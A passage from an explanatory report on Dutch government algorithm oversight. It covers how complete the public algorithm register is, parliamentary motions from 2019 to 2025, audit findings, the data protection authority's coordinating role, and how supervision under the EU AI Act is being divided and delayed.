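In July 2023 the government promised to bring the register up to date in 2025 by entering at least the high-risk algorithms, as the finance ministers recalled in the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de minister en de staatssecretarissen van Financiën* (2025). On 20 February 2025 Six Dijkstra described the aim more broadly, as filling the register by the end of the year, and noted that it held very little so far. In motion no. 1286 he asked every ministry to produce a plan before the summer for registering its impactful algorithms as well as its high-risk systems. He also asked for a progress letter at the end of 2025 stating whether the algorithms met the legal requirements.

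In motion no. 1287, Kathmann and Six Dijkstra proposed that public bodies clearly mention automated risk selection in their letters to citizens and explain how to object or complain. The government was to work out the details with the AP and report within three months. Zsolt Szabó, then state secretary for digitalisation, left both motions to the judgement of the House, according to the Tweede Kamer. He advised against a motion by Ergin for a list of algorithms whose selections affect people without meaningful human intervention, saying that the register already met that request. Ergin replied that only 4% of algorithms were in the register.

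The House adopted both no. 1286 and no. 1287 on 4 March 2025, more than a year after Kuik had left, and rejected Ergin's motion. The Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Inzet algoritmes en data-ethiek binnen de rijksoverheid* (2025) shows that only the CDA voted against no. 1286, again without a recorded reason, and that no. 1287 passed unanimously.

The ministries then sent their plans. The finance ministry reported in June that Customs had published all 48 of its impactful algorithms, while the benefits service had published only five and planned to keep publishing into 2026. The justice ministry sent its plan in July in the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Justitie en Veiligheid* (2025), which also covered the asylum ministry.

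### Coverage and quality in 2025 and 2026

The register grew quickly under this pressure. It held 675 algorithms on 1 January 2025 and 1,000 by September. On 18 December Van Marum told the Tweede Kamer that it held 1,214 from 300 public bodies, and that another 200 bodies had accounts but no published entries. Only 31 of the algorithms, or 2.6%, were high-risk AI systems. Another 572 were impactful, and the remaining 611, half of the register, were in a category the government considered less important. By May 2026 the register listed 1,424 algorithms, about 9% of Koekkoek's estimate of 16,000, if that estimate still holds.

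It is unclear whether the government met its deadline of the end of 2025 for registering high-risk systems. Thirteen days before the deadline, Van Marum repeated that central government bodies had agreed to register them all by then, but he did not say that they had done so. The ministries were to account for their entries in an annual report in May 2026. The government did not achieve its broader aim of a full register, since the benefits service was still planning entries for 2026.

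Van Marum also answered Six Dijkstra's question about the law by pointing to the register fields where readers could look: risk management and impact assessment for discrimination, human intervention for the role of staff, and purpose for how people are informed. On compliance, he wrote only that public bodies had built in the AP's safeguards to varying degrees and could do better. He promised a study of risk selection in practice, and a response to it, for the first quarter of 2026. The response, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* (2026), is dated 12 June.

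The central government audit service has since found that those fields often do not contain the answer. Digital Government, an official information site, announced the findings on 23 October 2026, and Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026) summarised them. The auditors examined 37 entries from ten central government bodies. Administrative details were nearly always in order, but most of the substantive fields did not follow the publication standard. The impact assessment field was empty in two thirds of the entries, and the considerations field listed almost only advantages. Outsiders could not understand a third of the entries at all.

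The auditors also found one reason algorithms are missing from the register. Five of the ten bodies had no procedure for registering algorithms they had bought, and it was not always clear whether the developer or the user should make the entry. The sample was small and included no municipalities, but Gemeente.nu considered the finding especially relevant to municipalities because they often use suppliers' software.

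In a parallel study of the Algorithm Framework at eight central government bodies, the auditors found that six had barely known of the framework beforehand. Only three could largely demonstrate that their algorithm complied with the GDPR. Van Marum relied heavily on the framework in arguing against a statutory duty, and these findings weaken that argument.

One of the missing algorithms is Persoonlijk begeleiden ("personal guidance"), which the benefits service has used since 2022 to find parents who may have to repay a large amount of childcare benefit and offer them help. More than 1,800 parents had accepted by June 2024. In May 2025 the Court of Audit warned that staff who investigate abuse could read the notes of these parents' conversations with their advisers. On 5 December 2026 Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026) reported, citing de Volkskrant,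 that the service was still using the algorithm and had not entered it in the register.

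## The data protection authority as coordinator of algorithm supervision

The Dutch data protection authority (AP) has coordinated the supervision of algorithms since January 2023. Its coordinating department looks for risks, brings supervisors together and explains rules, but it cannot order anyone to stop using an algorithm. The AP must use its existing GDPR powers for that, and these apply only when an algorithm processes personal data.

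### From the 2021 letter to the coalition agreement

On 10 June 2021 Dekker, Knops and two other members of the government sent the House a progress letter, Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Brief van de ministers van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties en voor Rechtsbescherming* (2021). The project group of civil servants had finished its work, and the ministers stood by their April 2020 position that there were, in principle, no legal gaps in the supervision of government, though they now conceded "some fragmentation" in practice.

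They wanted to strengthen the existing supervisors, help them agree on one set of criteria, and commission another evaluation in 2022. They did not propose a new supervisor. They also listed fifteen standards and tools for responsible algorithms, some still in development. The only one they marked as compulsory was the data protection impact assessment, which the GDPR already required.

The policy changed six months later, when the VVD, D66, the CDA and the Christian Union published their coalition agreement of 15 December 2021. It promised checks on algorithms for transparency, discrimination and arbitrariness, overseen by an "algorithm supervisor". The same four parties had split over the first algorithm motion in 2019. Their previous government had since resigned over the childcare benefits scandal.

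The budget annex to the agreement assigned the money to the AP, so the parties had largely settled who would do the work before anyone had defined it.

### The plans of 2022

The interior ministry started on that question in the spring of 2022, under State Secretary Van Huffelen. It hired the consultancy Privacy Company to develop scenarios, met nine supervisors in October and held four sessions with experts in late November. Van Huffelen reported the outcome to the House on 22 December in a policy note, the *Inrichtingsnota algoritmetoezichthouder* (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2022).

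The participants preferred a body that would support the other supervisors. Many experts thought that no single organisation could supervise all algorithms, because judging an algorithm requires knowledge of the field where it is used. Frissen and colleagues had advised against a separate supervisor in 2019 for the same reason. Participants showed little enthusiasm for a shared database of complaints or for a new complaints desk, which would add to the "jungle" of desks citizens already faced. They also warned the ministry to manage expectations, because the supervisor would not have enough money to solve every problem itself.

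Existing supervisors took part in these talks and had an interest in keeping their own responsibilities. Their preference for coordination is not neutral evidence that it works best, though the point about specialist knowledge still holds.

Van Huffelen presented the coordinating task as a first stage. Later the supervisor might check whether public bodies had carried out human rights assessments, filled in the algorithm register or followed the government's framework for algorithms. Some of this would require legislation, and she wanted to be guided by the European AI Act, which was still being negotiated. She traced the plan to the coalition agreement and a motion by Van Baarle of DENK on strengthening the watchdog function of existing supervisors. She did not mention the 2019 motions by Verhoeven and Van der Molen.

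### Money and staff

The coordinating task came with 1 million euros in 2023, 2 million in 2024, 3 million in 2025 and 3.6 million a year from 2026. Separately, the AP was to receive 2.61 million euros a year from 2023, more than twice that year's coordination budget, to strengthen its ordinary data protection supervision of algorithms.

The AP placed the new work in a department called Directie Coördinatie Algoritmes. It had fifteen staff in 2023, according to Computable, and was due to grow. Critics called the budget a drop in the ocean. The money was not meant to pay for supervision under the AI Act; Privacy Company noted in its advice that it was separate from any future AI authority.

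### What the coordinating department does

The policy note gives the department three tasks:

- **Spotting risks across sectors.** The department gathers signals from supervisors, interest groups and researchers, analyses them and publishes the results. It pays particular attention to discrimination, arbitrariness and lack of transparency.
- **Helping supervisors work together.** It organises meetings, supports joint projects and looks for algorithms that fall between two supervisors.
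- **Explaining norms.** With other supervisors, it works out what general legal rules require of someone who uses an algorithm, and gives guidance to groups such as small public bodies and technology start-ups.

Suppose several municipalities buy the same model for selecting benefit claimants. The department can notice the pattern, warn others about it and help supervisors compare what they know. If a municipality keeps using the model despite the warnings, a supervisor with legal powers over that municipality has to intervene. That supervisor may be the AP itself, acting as data protection authority.

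Explaining norms can still have large consequences, as the government found after a European ruling on credit scores produced by the German company SCHUFA. In a Tweede Kamer committee debate on 17 April 2024, Six Dijkstra said the state's lawyer had concluded that opaque risk profiles without a specific law behind them were very probably illegal. The government asked the AP for advice on how to read the law before deciding what to do about its own systems. A month later Harmen Krul of the CDA pressed for the result, because he feared that in the extreme case the tax authority would have to halt its checks.

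### The AP's older powers and the tax authority fine

As data protection authority, the AP can investigate an organisation that processes personal data, give it instructions and fine it. In December 2021, it fined the tax authority 2.75 million euros for the discriminatory use of parents' nationality, as Computable reported.

The AP announced the fine a year before the coordinating department opened. The fine was for the unlawful use of personal data and required no law on algorithms. The AP could impose a similar fine today, but the department does not add to its power to do so. The department might provide an earlier warning, which would have mattered more to the parents than a fine that one part of the state paid to another.

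The GDPR covers most algorithms that make decisions about individuals, because they use personal data. It applies less fully when a system uses data about areas or companies, or when the objection is that the system is unsafe or works badly.

### The dispute over a supervisor "that does not supervise"

A committee of the Tweede Kamer debated the new role on 15 February 2023. Van Baarle called the AP a supervisor that does not supervise. He wanted an organisation that would go into offices and companies every day and tell them to open their drawers and computers.

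Slootweg of the CDA suggested that the new supervisor was perhaps more of an "expertise centre". Renske Leijten of the SP took up the term and asked whether the Court of Audit might be a more logical choice, since it already looked inside algorithms. She warned that the choice of the AP would soon be impossible to reverse. She also said that the AP had been short of money and staff for years and was now being given yet more tasks. Slootweg preferred to give the supervisor as many "teeth" as possible before arguing about where it belonged.

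Even the coalition parties were unsure what the AP's role would be. Hind Dekker-Abdulaziz of D66 asked whether it would be a consultative body or an active supervisor. She assumed that it would look only at central government, but the policy note covers all sectors of society, including business.

Van Huffelen replied that the AP did have enforcement powers, and pointed to the fine. She distinguished its role as an enforcer from its work developing norms with other supervisors. When Barbara Kathmann of the PvdA asked what would happen if those supervisors refused to cooperate, Van Huffelen again referred to the AP's powers over personal data. She acknowledged that there was no legal basis yet for supervising algorithms more broadly.

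Slootweg also asked whether a new algorithm needed the AP's approval before anyone could use it. Van Huffelen said no, and thought the AP would probably not get that role. At least for the time being, this ruled out the supervisor Verhoeven had described in 2019, which could refuse an algorithm in advance.

Both sides were largely right, because Van Huffelen was describing the whole AP, while her critics were describing the task that the coalition agreement had added to it.

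### Motion no. 988

In motion no. 988, put to the House on 28 March 2023, Leijten objected that the AP was not an algorithm supervisor but would have to function as an "expertise centre", and that Van Huffelen herself was managing expectations because of the limited resources. Because algorithms could lead to discrimination and exclusion, she asked the government to organise and equip the AP to supervise "the operation, use and content of algorithms".

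That wording isn't limited to personal data, so carrying it out in full would probably have required a change in the law. Van Huffelen advised against the motion, but according to the Tweede Kamer she also said the government was already going to do what Leijten asked. She mentioned the AP's extra money and its coordinating department, neither of which would have given the AP the wider power.

The House rejected the motion on 4 April. The Tweede Kamer lists thirteen groups and single members in favour, among them the SP, GroenLinks, the PvdA, DENK, Volt and BBB. All four coalition parties voted against, including D66 and the CDA, whose members had started the campaign for an algorithm supervisor in 2019. Kuik was still a member of the CDA group. Slootweg had asked for a supervisor with teeth seven weeks earlier. The record contains no explanation for his group's vote.

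On the same day, the House adopted a motion by Kathmann, Van Baarle and Bouchallikh, with the CDA and the VVD in favour. It asked the government to study whether teams of experts with full, confidential access to an algorithm could help combat discrimination. So a majority was willing to explore deeper inspection, but not to ask for the AP to carry it out.

### Slootweg's motions

Slootweg tabled two motions of his own in the debate of 28 March, both concerning the position of citizens. In No. 993, he requested that public bodies disclose, within two years, the personal data and algorithms behind their decisions. He argued that many residents do not know an algorithm helps decide whether they qualify for a scheme.

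In No. 994, Slootweg asked the government to strengthen the position of people who want to hold a public body to account for errors caused by an algorithm, and to consider whether the General Administrative Law Act (Algemene wet bestuursrecht) should be extended or made more explicit for this purpose. The act sets general rules for how public bodies take decisions and how people can object to them.

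The two requests belong together because people can hardly challenge an algorithm if they do not know it contributed to a decision, and knowing is of limited use if they have no way to get the decision corrected.

Van Huffelen left both motions to the judgement of the House, but she found the two-year deadline difficult and could not promise that the bill then in preparation would include the second request. The House adopted both motions unanimously. In March 2025, a month before the two-year deadline, it adopted the motion by Kathmann and Six Dijkstra on mentioning automated risk selection in letters to citizens, which suggests that public bodies were not yet doing so consistently.

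### The visa risk score

A case at the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, which used an automated risk score in assessing visa applications, tested how much the new arrangement had changed. The Rijks ICT Gilde, a team of IT specialists within central government, warned that the algorithm discriminated by nationality and sex. The ministry then asked a Canadian IT company for a second opinion.

Tjebbe van Oostenbruggen of NSC raised this on 16 May 2024, in a Tweede Kamer debate published as *Inzet algoritmes en data-ethiek*. He called the company virtually unknown and asked why ministries with concrete signs of discrimination still did not turn to the AP's coordinating department. He suggested that the ministry had hired an outside firm to support its own position, and wanted concrete measures to prevent this from happening again.

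Van Huffelen answered that the AP had been involved. She did not say when, how or through which department, but promised a letter from the foreign minister with the details. Given her answer, the case does not prove that the ministry bypassed the AP altogether.

This case illustrates a weakness in supervision by coordination. The policy note does not require ministries to report a warning like this one to the coordinating department, or to follow its advice. The AP could still investigate under the GDPR, because a score based on an applicant's nationality and sex uses personal data.

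A month earlier, Six Dijkstra had said that in several scandals someone had spotted the discrimination in time, but the people in charge had ignored the warning. He preferred a strong AP that could push its decisions through, over "all those expensive external consultancy firms". If he was right that ignored warnings were the cause, detecting risks better solves only part of the problem.

### Expansion and risk reports

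In a letter of 21 December 2023, Van Huffelen described the department's tasks from 2024 onward as coordinating, signalling and supporting, in addition to the AP's regular supervision. The expansion added to the department's activities but did not give it an enforcement role.

As a new activity, the department would find out where people can report problems with algorithms and whether they manage to find those places. In 2022 the experts had rejected a new complaints desk because there were already so many.

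The department also had to publish a national risk analysis twice a year. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Rapportage AI- & Algoritmerisico's Nederland* (2023), the autumn edition, covers systems that can affect people or groups, from a single simple algorithm to very complex applications. This scope is broader than the AI Act's high-risk category and includes companies as well as the state.

The AP also issues separate warnings. On 12 February 2026, it warned of major security risks in AI agents such as OpenClaw, which are programs that carry out tasks on a user's computer with little supervision. The government cited this warning in answers to the House (Tweede Kamer, 2026). Such warnings can reach far more organisations than an investigation, but they are not binding.

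### The division of work under the AI Act

The AI Act could give the AP the enforcement powers that Van Huffelen had said were still missing. The regulation sets requirements for AI across the European Union, bans some uses and leaves most enforcement to supervisors in each member state.

The AP shares the coordinating role with the Dutch Authority for Digital Infrastructure (Rijksinspectie Digitale Infrastructuur, RDI), the former telecoms agency. The two proposed a division of labour in a joint letter of 7 November 2023 (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens en Rijksinspectie Digitale Infrastructuur, 2023). The RDI could coordinate supervision where AI is part of products already subject to safety supervision, such as machines, and the AP could coordinate it for the uses that the AI Act lists as high-risk because of their effect on people.

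The government largely followed this line in a 2026 letter, the Tweede Kamer's *Verbinding in het toezicht via coordinatie, expertise en infrastructuur* (2026). Its main choices were:

| Subject | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| Banned AI practices and transparency duties | AP |
| High-risk uses in biometrics, education, recruitment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and democratic processes | AP |
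| Creditworthiness and insurance pricing at financial institutions | Financial markets authority (AFM) and the central bank (DNB) |
| AI in the courts | Procurator General at the Supreme Court and the chair of the Council of State's administrative law division |
| Lifts and pressure equipment | Labour inspectorate |
| Central contact point for the AI Act | RDI |

The AFM and DNB also handle banned practices and transparency duties in their part of the financial sector. The courts have their own arrangement to protect judicial independence, as Conventus Law explains.

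The AP's share of supervision includes many of the decisions that had worried the House since 2019. For example, the AP would supervise an AI system that helps decide who receives a public benefit, even if a complaint about it had nothing to do with privacy.

### The Dutch law and the European delay

The AP can use these powers only once the Netherlands has passed an implementing law. The government chose to take its time over the design and, according to the Tweede Kamer (2026), accepted that the law would probably take effect later than the AI Act requires. State Secretary Aerdts, responsible for the digital economy, opened a public consultation on the draft on 20 April 2026, which closed on 1 June according to SAIG. Ten days later the AFM sent the finance minister its assessment of whether it could carry out the law, *Uitvoeringstoets inzake Uitvoeringswet AI-verordening* (2026). As far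 as is known, parliament had not passed the law by early December 2026.

Meanwhile, the European Union postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. The European Commission had proposed the delay to reduce the burden on business, according to a Dutch government assessment printed by the Tweede Kamer. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, a few days before most of those duties would have started. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, which include benefits and law enforcement, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

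The delay gives the Netherlands more time to pass its implementing law before the high-risk duties begin. It does not help with the bans on certain AI practices, most of which have applied since February 2025. Until the law is in force, a Dutch supervisor that finds a banned system must base any action on other legislation, which for the AP usually means the GDPR.

The new powers will also leave much of the state's software outside the high-risk regime, because public bodies have classified very few of the algorithms in the public register as high-risk AI systems. Some of these classifications may be wrong, and checking them would be a useful early task for the AP. For algorithms outside that regime, intervention will still come mainly through the GDPR and the supervisors of each policy field.
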